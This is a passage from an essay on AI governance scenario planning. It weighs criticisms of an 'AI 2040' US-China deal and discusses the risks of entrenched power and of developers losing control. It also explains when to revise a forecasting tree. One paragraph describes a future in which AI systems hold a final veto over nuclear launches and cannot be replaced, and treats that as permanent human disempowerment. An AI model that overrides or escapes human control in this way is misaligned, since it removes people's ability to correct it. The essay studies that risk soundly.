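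Other critics doubt that the two countries would reach a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can't settle who keeps the lead or who sets the limits. The plan attracts China by letting its companies catch up, which is what Washington would be least willing to accept. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions, so it isn't clear what would happen if the US wanted to raise the limit on AI in 2033 and China didn't. These objections seem more serious than doubts about counting chips, because better technology wouldn't resolve them.

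Plan A also has a gap that matters for entrenched power. A reader of the launch post noticed that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the plan, although it would have strong political reasons to do so. Such a takeover would be the single project described at the start of this section. Replying to another critic, a defender of the plan admits that the US and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but argues that rival plans carry the same risk and that Plan A at least puts advanced AI in the hands of more companies and countries. The team lists American domestic governance among its open questions, as an area of particular uncertainty.

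The ending needs the same scrutiny as the catastrophes. In Astral Codex Ten's account, people still make policy after 2040, but AI systems have the final say over nuclear weapons and can refuse an order to launch them. If nobody could replace those systems or change their aims, this future would count as permanent disempowerment under the definition used here, even if people lived well. Someone who finds that future acceptable should change the definition for the whole tree rather than make an exception for one path.

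### When to rebuild the tree

If an event is already on the tree, such as AI automating most AI research, the builder usually needs to change only the numbers.

If the government took over the AI companies, the tree would need new nodes, because raising the existing probabilities would not be enough. Two of the current nodes cover whether developers will lose control and whether a small group will seize power, on the assumption that developers and government can check each other. After a takeover, the same officials may build the systems and supervise them. The tree would therefore need nodes for whether anyone can dismiss the project's head and whether judges and legislators can see what instructions its models receive.

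After a surprising event, the builder can quickly test the tree by asking two people to mark, separately, where the event belongs on it. If they choose different branches, or can't find one, she should redraw that part. She should also redraw it if events happen in an order the tree doesn't allow, because the later probabilities depend on a history that didn't occur. If indicators on supposedly unrelated branches repeatedly go off together, the tree is probably missing a common cause.

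Some changes are too gradual to trigger any of these tests, so the builder should also set a date for a full review. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US National Planning Scenarios, a set of 15 from the mid-2000s. Twelve were about terrorism, and the set kept shaping the government's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.
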